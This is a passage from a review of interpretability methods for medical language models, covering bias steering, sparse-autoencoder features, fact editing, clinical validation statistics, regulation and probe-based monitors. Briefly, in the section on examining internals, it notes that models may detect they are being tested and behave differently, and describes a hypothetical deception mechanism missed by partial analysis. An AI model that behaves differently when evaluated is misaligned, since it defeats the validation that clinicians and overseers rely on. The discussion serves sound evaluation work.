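Some interventions on hidden states have large effects. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to describe imaginary patients. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it described, compared with about 76% of actual patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

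The researchers saved the output of a feed-forward block for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male". They then inserted it at the name of the disease while the model read its instructions. At normal strength this did little, but at double strength the model made every patient a man and its text remained fluent. The output saved for "prostate" worked too. It also changed "she" to "he" or "his" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses and secretaries.

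This goes much too far as a correction, because an all-male set of patients is less realistic than the original one. Ahsan and colleagues were looking for where the model represents gender, and found it concentrated around one middle layer. Race was more spread out, and changing it worked better when they patched several layers together.

They also used the method to look for bias. They took hospital notes for women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and set the patient's gender or race by changing OLMo's hidden states. OLMo judged patients at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often as women than as men, and 8.25 points more often as Black patients than as white ones. Stating the gender or race in the prompt produced gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points in the same directions, so a hospital could detect this kind of bias without access to the model's internals.

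Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2 models that responded to "African American" also responded to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening this feature raised the share of patients the model considered at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 80 points in the 9-billion-parameter one. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, so reading them would not have alerted a clinician to the bias.

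Removing the bias was harder. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Switching off the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. On more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient from hospital notes, switching off all the race-related features changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial difference in four of five tasks and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that realistic notes mix race with clinical concepts, which would make it hard to remove race without damaging the clinical concepts.

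### Steering models that read X-rays

Models that read medical images can change their answer when a user rewords the question. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) traced some of these changes in MedGemma 4B to one sparse autoencoder feature. The feature was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and nearly inactive for "Big heart?", which means the same thing. The model tended to answer "no" when the feature was active.

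| Method | Answers that change with rewording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Every question put into one template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off random features had no effect, so this feature contributes to the problem. The intervention made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. Using the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" achieved two-thirds of the gain in consistency with about half the loss of accuracy, and it works on any model.

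In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations in three models that write chest X-ray reports. They switched off autoencoder features one at a time and counted the errors in the resulting reports. They then suppressed features that seemed to cause errors and doubled those that seemed to prevent them. They added only the difference made by these edits to the hidden state, because replacing the whole state with the autoencoder's copy had badly degraded the reports at all but low strengths.

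A combined quality score improved by 5.4% to 17.0% across the three models. But the error counts for one of them, RadVLM, on 3,314 test images are less encouraging:

| Error | Before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
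| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

A steering method meant to reduce hallucinations produced 21% more false findings. The main component of the quality score still rose because it is the number of correct findings divided by the total of correct findings and errors, where errors include both missed and false findings. For example, a report with two correct findings and five errors scores 2/7, or 0.29. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds three false ones, the report has three correct findings and seven errors, and its score rises to 3/10, or 0.30.

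Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards more complete reporting, partly through repeated stock phrases. That could be worthwhile where a radiologist checks every report and missed findings are the main danger. On a second collection of X-rays, the same settings reduced total errors by 713, so the trade-off isn't always this bad. But the features linked to errors differed between models, so developers would have to search for them again in each new model.

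### Rewriting a fact in the weights

An edit to a model's weights is permanent, whereas steering has to be applied during every reply. Editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "metformin", "is contraindicated when eGFR is below" and "30". According to *MedREK* (2025), a good edit should change the answer to one question, also change the answers to similar questions (*generality*), and leave unrelated answers alone (*locality*).

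The best-known methods locate a layer and rewrite part of it. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a feed-forward block as a memory in which a weight matrix $W$ turns a pattern $\mathbf{k}$ into content $W\mathbf{k}$. To edit the metformin rule, the program records the pattern $\mathbf{k}$ that "metformin" produces at the chosen layer. It then searches for content $\mathbf{v}^*$ that would make the model complete the sentence with the new answer. In simplified form, the edit is

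$$W'=W+\frac{(\mathbf{v}^*-W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{k}^\top}{\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{k}}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $\mathbf{k}$ gives $\mathbf{v}^*$, as intended. But the edit also changes the content for any other drug, with pattern $\mathbf{k}_2$, by a fraction $\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{k}_2/\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{k}$ of the metformin change. If that fraction is 0.3 for a related diabetes drug, the edit adds 30% of the metformin change to that drug's content. ROME includes a correction that reduces this spillover on average. MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit confines changes to directions that existing knowledge barely uses.

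### Tests on medical facts

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested these editors on exam questions that a model had answered wrongly. After each edit, they asked the original question, a question that applied the same fact to a new clinical scenario, and an unrelated one that the model had previously answered correctly. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions from MedMCQA:

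| Method | Edited question correct | New scenario correct | Unrelated question still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |

Earlier studies reported success rates above 90% for general facts. The medical results are even worse than they look, because each question has four options. A model that an edit had reduced to guessing would get 25% right, so MEMIT's 28.3% is hardly evidence that the edit taught the model anything. Chen and colleagues had the model write an explanation of the correct answer and used that as the text to edit in, which improved the results by an average of 6.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model.

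Damage also increases with the number of edits. After 50 MEMIT edits, Llama-3.1-8B produced strings of random punctuation, and its scores on school mathematics and a general trivia test fell to zero, the latter from 51.9%. AlphaEdit mostly preserved these general abilities after 100 edits, but accuracy on a separate set of medical questions fell by 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 28.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

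*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) used real changes in cancer evidence instead of exam questions. It gave 283 findings from 2025 onwards, in weekly batches, to five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each finding compared two treatments, and the tests on it became more demanding, from the original question to an open request for a treatment recommendation.

MEMOIR, which stores updates in an added memory, raised accuracy by 60 percentage points on the original questions and 51 on reworded ones. The gain fell to 14 points when the question named the two treatments in the opposite order, and there was no gain on treatment recommendations. GRACE, which looks up stored edits, raised accuracy by 46 points on the original questions but only 0.5 on reworded ones. None of the 12 methods meaningfully improved treatment recommendations, which matter most to a patient.

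MEMIT and AlphaEdit also seriously damaged knowledge of neighbouring facts about cancer. AlphaEdit even lowered accuracy by 9 points on the questions it was supposed to fix. Its better results in Chen's study came from at most 100 edits, so the larger number of updates may explain why it did worse here.

Putting the correct evidence for the new findings in the prompt improved scores on every kind of task by about 20 to 50 points. But a standard keyword search returned the right document in its top three results only about 40% of the time. For a hospital whose guidelines keep changing, improving that search looks more promising than editing the model's weights.

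### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

Editing methods like ROME are based on the assumption that the best place to make a change is where patching has the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on general facts and found that patching results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. An edit can succeed at a layer where patching had little effect, because it only has to insert a strong enough signal somewhere before the answer.

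None of these studies ran a comparable test on medical facts, but their results suggest the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues chose layers 4 to 8 by experimenting with editing. Light fine-tuning, which doesn't locate individual facts, beat ROME on all three measures in the table above. In Thede's study, continued training raised scores on questions with the treatments reversed by 19 points, compared with 14 for MEMOIR, but it also made the models lose many of the earlier updates.

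The redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found is a possible explanation. If a model can reach the same fact through several sets of layers, rewriting one set may change its answer to one question but not to another that depends on the same fact. A model edited to give the current metformin limit could state it correctly when asked, but still apply the old creatinine rule to a patient's chart.

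## What validation for medical use requires and what interpretability adds

Clinical validation means gathering evidence that a product works for a specific medical use. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read patients' charts and warn its pharmacists about drugs that poor kidney function rules out. The hospital needs evidence about that product doing that job for patients like its own. High exam scores wouldn't justify relying on it, and neither would a good study of the same model writing discharge summaries.

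Validation starts with the *intended use*. A usable definition would be that the product warns a pharmacist whenever an adult inpatient's latest eGFR is below the limit on the label of any of 60 listed drugs. This specifies the users, the patients and what counts as a miss, whereas "improves medication safety" is too vague to test.

The hospital then collects *representative cases*, ideally by taking every eligible patient over several months. This includes charts with missing blood tests or two conflicting eGFR values, which someone picking clear examples would leave out. Experts should decide the right answer for each chart before they see the model's output, so it can't influence them.

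The next step is a *comparison with current care*. The hospital already has pharmacists, and perhaps a simple alert in its prescribing software. The useful comparison is between pharmacists working with and without the model, because people often ignore a model's good suggestions, as the doctors in the NOHARM trial did.

A *prospective study* tests the model on new patients instead of old records. The hospital can first run the model without showing staff its warnings, and check whether it works when test results are late and notes are half-finished. It can then show the warnings to staff in randomly chosen wards and measure the effect on prescriptions and patients. After launch, the hospital keeps *monitoring* the model and repeats part of the validation whenever the model changes.

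### How many cases it takes

If a system's true error rate is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 cases and no errors, the limit is 0.1%. A system with a perfect record in 3,000 cases could still make one error in every 1,000, or 50 a year in a hospital with 50,000 such cases. A single error during the test raises the number of cases required:

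| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

A system with an acceptable error rate can easily fail the 3,000-case test. If its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing the test without an error. A hospital planning a study should therefore expect to need more than 3,000 cases.

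When the hospital measures missed warnings, only patients who need a warning count towards the 3,000. If 5% of inpatients need one, the hospital has to review about 60,000 charts. Cases from the same ward also tend to resemble each other. If the 3,000 came from 30 wards with 100 cases each, and the correlation within a ward were just 0.02, they would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent cases, and the upper limit would be roughly 0.3%.

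Comparing two ways of working is also demanding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. If pharmacists miss 2% of problems alone and 1% with the model, that is about 2,300 problem cases per group. Normand's study of medication reviews, one of the better ones, had 206 in total.

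### After an update

An evaluation describes the model version that the researchers tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, points out that the result becomes less reliable as the model's weights change. A hospital can't repeat a 60,000-chart study every few months, but it can keep a private set of cases and run both the old and new versions on it.

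Suppose the old version gets 40 of 3,000 stored cases wrong and the new version gets 55 wrong. If these were two separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). But both versions answered the same cases, so the hospital can count the answers that changed. If the update corrected 10 answers and made 25 right answers wrong, the test statistic is $(25-10)/\sqrt{25+10}=2.5$, and p is about 0.01. Someone can also read the 25 newly wrong answers to see whether they have something in common, such as one drug or one style of note.

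This works only if the hospital knows that an update has happened and can still run the old version. A contract with the supplier can require both.

### What US and EU law covers

In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To be excluded, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. For the kidney warnings, that basis would be the patient's eGFR and the drug label. A diagram of the model's features wouldn't help a pharmacist check the eGFR or the label.

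A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to software that counts as a medical device. The maker can then release the updates the plan covers without filing a new application for each one.

In the European Union, software that its maker intends for a medical purpose already has to meet the rules for medical devices, which include a clinical evaluation. The AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management and monitoring after launch. The EU postponed those duties in July 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

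| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the duties above |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (Annex I) |

As of December 2026, the high-risk rules don't yet apply to any medical AI, partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

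The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also exempts older products. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, though a company might argue that a minor update doesn't.

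Medical devices might still escape most of these duties, although they did not get the exemption that industrial AI won in May 2026, as the trade association MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). A separate proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to another part of the Act, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept this proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the proposal is not yet law.

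Medical rules in both the US and Europe depend on what the maker intends, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside them. A company that offers its chatbot for general use and doesn't promote it for diagnosis or treatment doesn't have to show that its answers about metformin are safe. The EU's rules for general-purpose models still apply, but they don't require a clinical study. Another company that builds the same model into a product for checking prescriptions may need one. A patient who asks the chatbot at home, with no pharmacist to check the answer, therefore has less legal protection than a patient in hospital.

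A hospital could also take on the maker's duties by accident. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation becomes legally responsible as the provider of a general-purpose system if it puts the system to a new use that makes it high-risk.

### Whether doctors need an explanation

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing how it works, because trials have shown that it does. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) takes a similar view of medical AI. It recommends thorough validation rather than reliance on explanations, because current methods can't reliably explain an individual decision. For instance, a heat map on a chest X-ray may show that a model relied on one part of the lung, but not what it detected there. A doctor is likely to assume that the model detected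 the same abnormality they would look for.

Rudin (2019) agrees that such explanations are unreliable but draws a different conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She therefore wants people to make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand directly.

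No one has built a general-purpose language model that a person can understand in this way. Some models base their outputs on concepts that people chose in advance, but Barez and colleagues note that these models are less accurate when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by also using other information, which makes them less interpretable.

Rudin's advice is more useful for parts of a task. The metformin limit is one line in a drug database, so the hospital could use a language model only to find the latest eGFR and the drug list in a messy chart, then have an ordinary program apply the limit. A pharmacist could check both inputs and the rule. The model could still misread the chart, but it couldn't apply the old creatinine rule.

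Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations, used appropriately, might foster trust in AI from a social, technical and legal perspective. But an explanation is harmful if it makes people trust an untrustworthy system more.

Barez and colleagues make a better case for examining a model's internals. Two models can give the same answers to every test question even if one uses the right clinical information and the other relies on a shortcut that works only in the test. Models may also have seen the test questions in training, or may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

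Good clinical validation uses new cases from the hospital's own records, which can't have been in the training data, and a silent trial on live patients, which gives the model the same kind of input as ordinary use. But the model may still rely on shortcuts that fail when a patient differs from all the previous ones in a way that matters. Interpretability would be valuable if it could predict which differences matter.

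The survey also reports that the methods are still far from doing this reliably. Prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its internals, and current tools for reading hidden states have not clearly improved AI agents that investigate other models. The survey recommends combining such analysis with behavioural tests and never treating it as sufficient evidence.

### Finding failures and shortcuts

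Interpretability seems most useful for suggesting what to test. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan's feature for formally worded questions is a reason to test an X-ray model with both "Is cardiomegaly present?" and "Big heart?" The results show how often the wording changes the model's answer, without relying on the feature's label. If the suggestion is wrong, the hospital has wasted only a few tests.

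The same approach can expose bias, as with the race-related feature that Ahsan and Wallace found. A hospital can follow up by changing only the patient's race in a set of charts and comparing the model's advice. It could run that test without interpretability, since race is an obvious thing to check. Interpretability would add more when the model relies on a shortcut nobody would think to test, such as the template one clinic uses for its notes.

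It is much harder to show that a shortcut is absent than to show that one is present. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe, but the mechanism is in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state exactly how much they examined, which also applies to a search for racial bias.

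### What a monitor's alarms are worth

A probe could also watch the model at work and flag doubtful answers for a pharmacist. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, and that the monitor has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. For 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right answers | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

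Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

The alarms become less reliable as the model improves. With the same monitor, 67% of alarms would be correct if the model got 20% of answers wrong, but fewer than 1% if it got 0.1% wrong. A probe that performs well on difficult exam questions could therefore raise mostly false alarms in a clinic.

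A monitor can be useful even if only 14% of its alarms are correct. A pharmacist who checked the 114 flagged answers would find 16 errors, compared with about two in 114 answers chosen at random. The error rate is 0.45% among the unflagged answers, compared with 2% among all answers. But staff who see six false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms, and they may stop reading unflagged answers. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed 5% of the 98 correct answers that the monitor flagged, they would add about five errors while correcting at most 16.

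Published probes may raise too many false alarms for clinical use. To catch 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on medical exams, Vankadaru's probe had to flag 24% of the correct answers. At the same sensitivity and specificity, if only 2% of answers were wrong, about 6% of the answers it flagged would be errors. For half of the flagged answers to be errors, a monitor with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of 98.4%, which means flagging only about 1.6% of correct answers. Because some probes mainly respond to vocabulary, a hospital would have to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own cases.

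### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A *knowledge graph* is a database of concepts joined by labelled links, such as "treats" between a drug and a disease. A program can check an answer against one without access to the model that wrote the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a checker, called FAITH, in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*.

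FAITH first uses GPT-4o to break an answer into claims with two concepts and a relation, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" (a lung disease). It matches the concepts to entries in UMLS, the collection of medical vocabularies that Li's group used for true-or-false statements, and finds the shortest path between them. For a path with $m$ links, the claim's score is

$$W=\frac{S}{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_m},\qquad c_j=\frac{g_j}{a_j}.$$

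$S$ measures how similar in meaning the relations on the path are to the claimed relation. Each link $j$ adds a penalty $c_j$. The penalty is lower if the link's type of relation is closely associated with the claimed one in the graph (a high $a_j$), and higher if the link leads to a concept with many connections (a high $g_j$). For the last link, which leads to the claim's second concept, $g_j$ is 1. A claim scores well if a short path of similar relations supports it, and worse if the path is long or runs through a very general concept, such as "disease", that connects to almost everything. The answer's score is the average over its claims.

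Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to grade five answers each. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' grades at 0.70, compared with 0.08 for BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap. The study used only 16 questions with three possible answers each, so this result is based on at most 48 different answers, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official answer key, so the study provides no direct evidence about newer models.

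FAITH was less accurate at identifying which claim was wrong. When clinicians marked the worst claim in a flawed answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. The clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. These figures come from answers that clinicians had already marked down. In practice, most answers would be right, so a larger share of FAITH's alarms would be false.

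A knowledge graph can catch some errors that a probe is likely to miss. If a model has learned a false link between a familiar drug and a disease, its hidden states may look much the same as when it recalls a fact, but the false link should still score low in the graph. A pharmacist can also inspect the path behind a low score. In a test on MedQA, withholding GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers improved accuracy more than withholding the answers the model was most uncertain about.

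But FAITH doesn't score a claim if it can't match the concepts, and it can't detect omissions. It would also have trouble with the metformin limit, because a link between two concepts can represent "metformin is contraindicated in kidney failure" but not the thresholds "below 30" and "below 45". Its performance also depends on the quality of the graph, and it did worse when the researchers deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added false links.

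A hospital could combine the two methods. Suppose a probe and a graph checker each had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, their mistakes were independent, and 20 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. If staff reviewed only answers that both methods flagged, they would see about 13 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 1,000, so 57% of the flagged answers would be wrong. They would miss about seven of the 20 errors, compared with four using one method alone. Real mistakes probably overlap, since rare drugs are hard for both methods, so the gain would be smaller.

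### Certifying that knowledge is sound

Interpretability can't yet certify that a model's medical knowledge is sound. The methods don't check whether an answer is true, and they cover only part of a model.

Even careful explanations of very small networks have needed revision. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that had learned a simple type of algebra. One team explained the method the networks used, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a large language model that advises on thousands of drugs.

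There is also no way to turn such an explanation into an error rate. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 independent cases, a hospital can calculate that its true error rate is probably below 0.1%. Nobody has a similar formula for an attribution graph, so a regulator who received one wouldn't know how many fewer cases to require. For now, it is safest to require the same number.

### Who can look inside

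Most research on medical knowledge inside models uses open models, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Many clinical products run on closed models, which hospitals can use only by sending and receiving text. The main medical example that used a closed model is the preeclampsia trace in Claude 3.5 Haiku, carried out by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model.

Results from one model don't transfer safely to another, as Marinescu's maps and Nooralahzadeh's error features showed. A probe also depends on the exact weights it was trained on, so the developer may have to retrain and revalidate it after every model update. Model size is another obstacle, because training one kind of feature-finding network for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips, according to Barez and colleagues.

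A hospital that wants to use these methods could run an open model on its own computers, as Normand's team could have done with gpt-oss-120b. This would give it full access to the hidden states, but the model might be less capable, and better answers may protect patients more than a monitor does. The hospital could instead have a small open model read a closed model's answers and apply a probe to the small model, as in *Grounding Probes*, though this would check only the text of the answers.

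The company that makes a closed model could run the probe itself and send a warning with each answer. The hospital could test whether the warnings are useful without seeing the hidden states. It would compare the warnings with its own experts' verdicts on a few thousand cases and calculate their sensitivity and specificity, as it would for any other diagnostic test.
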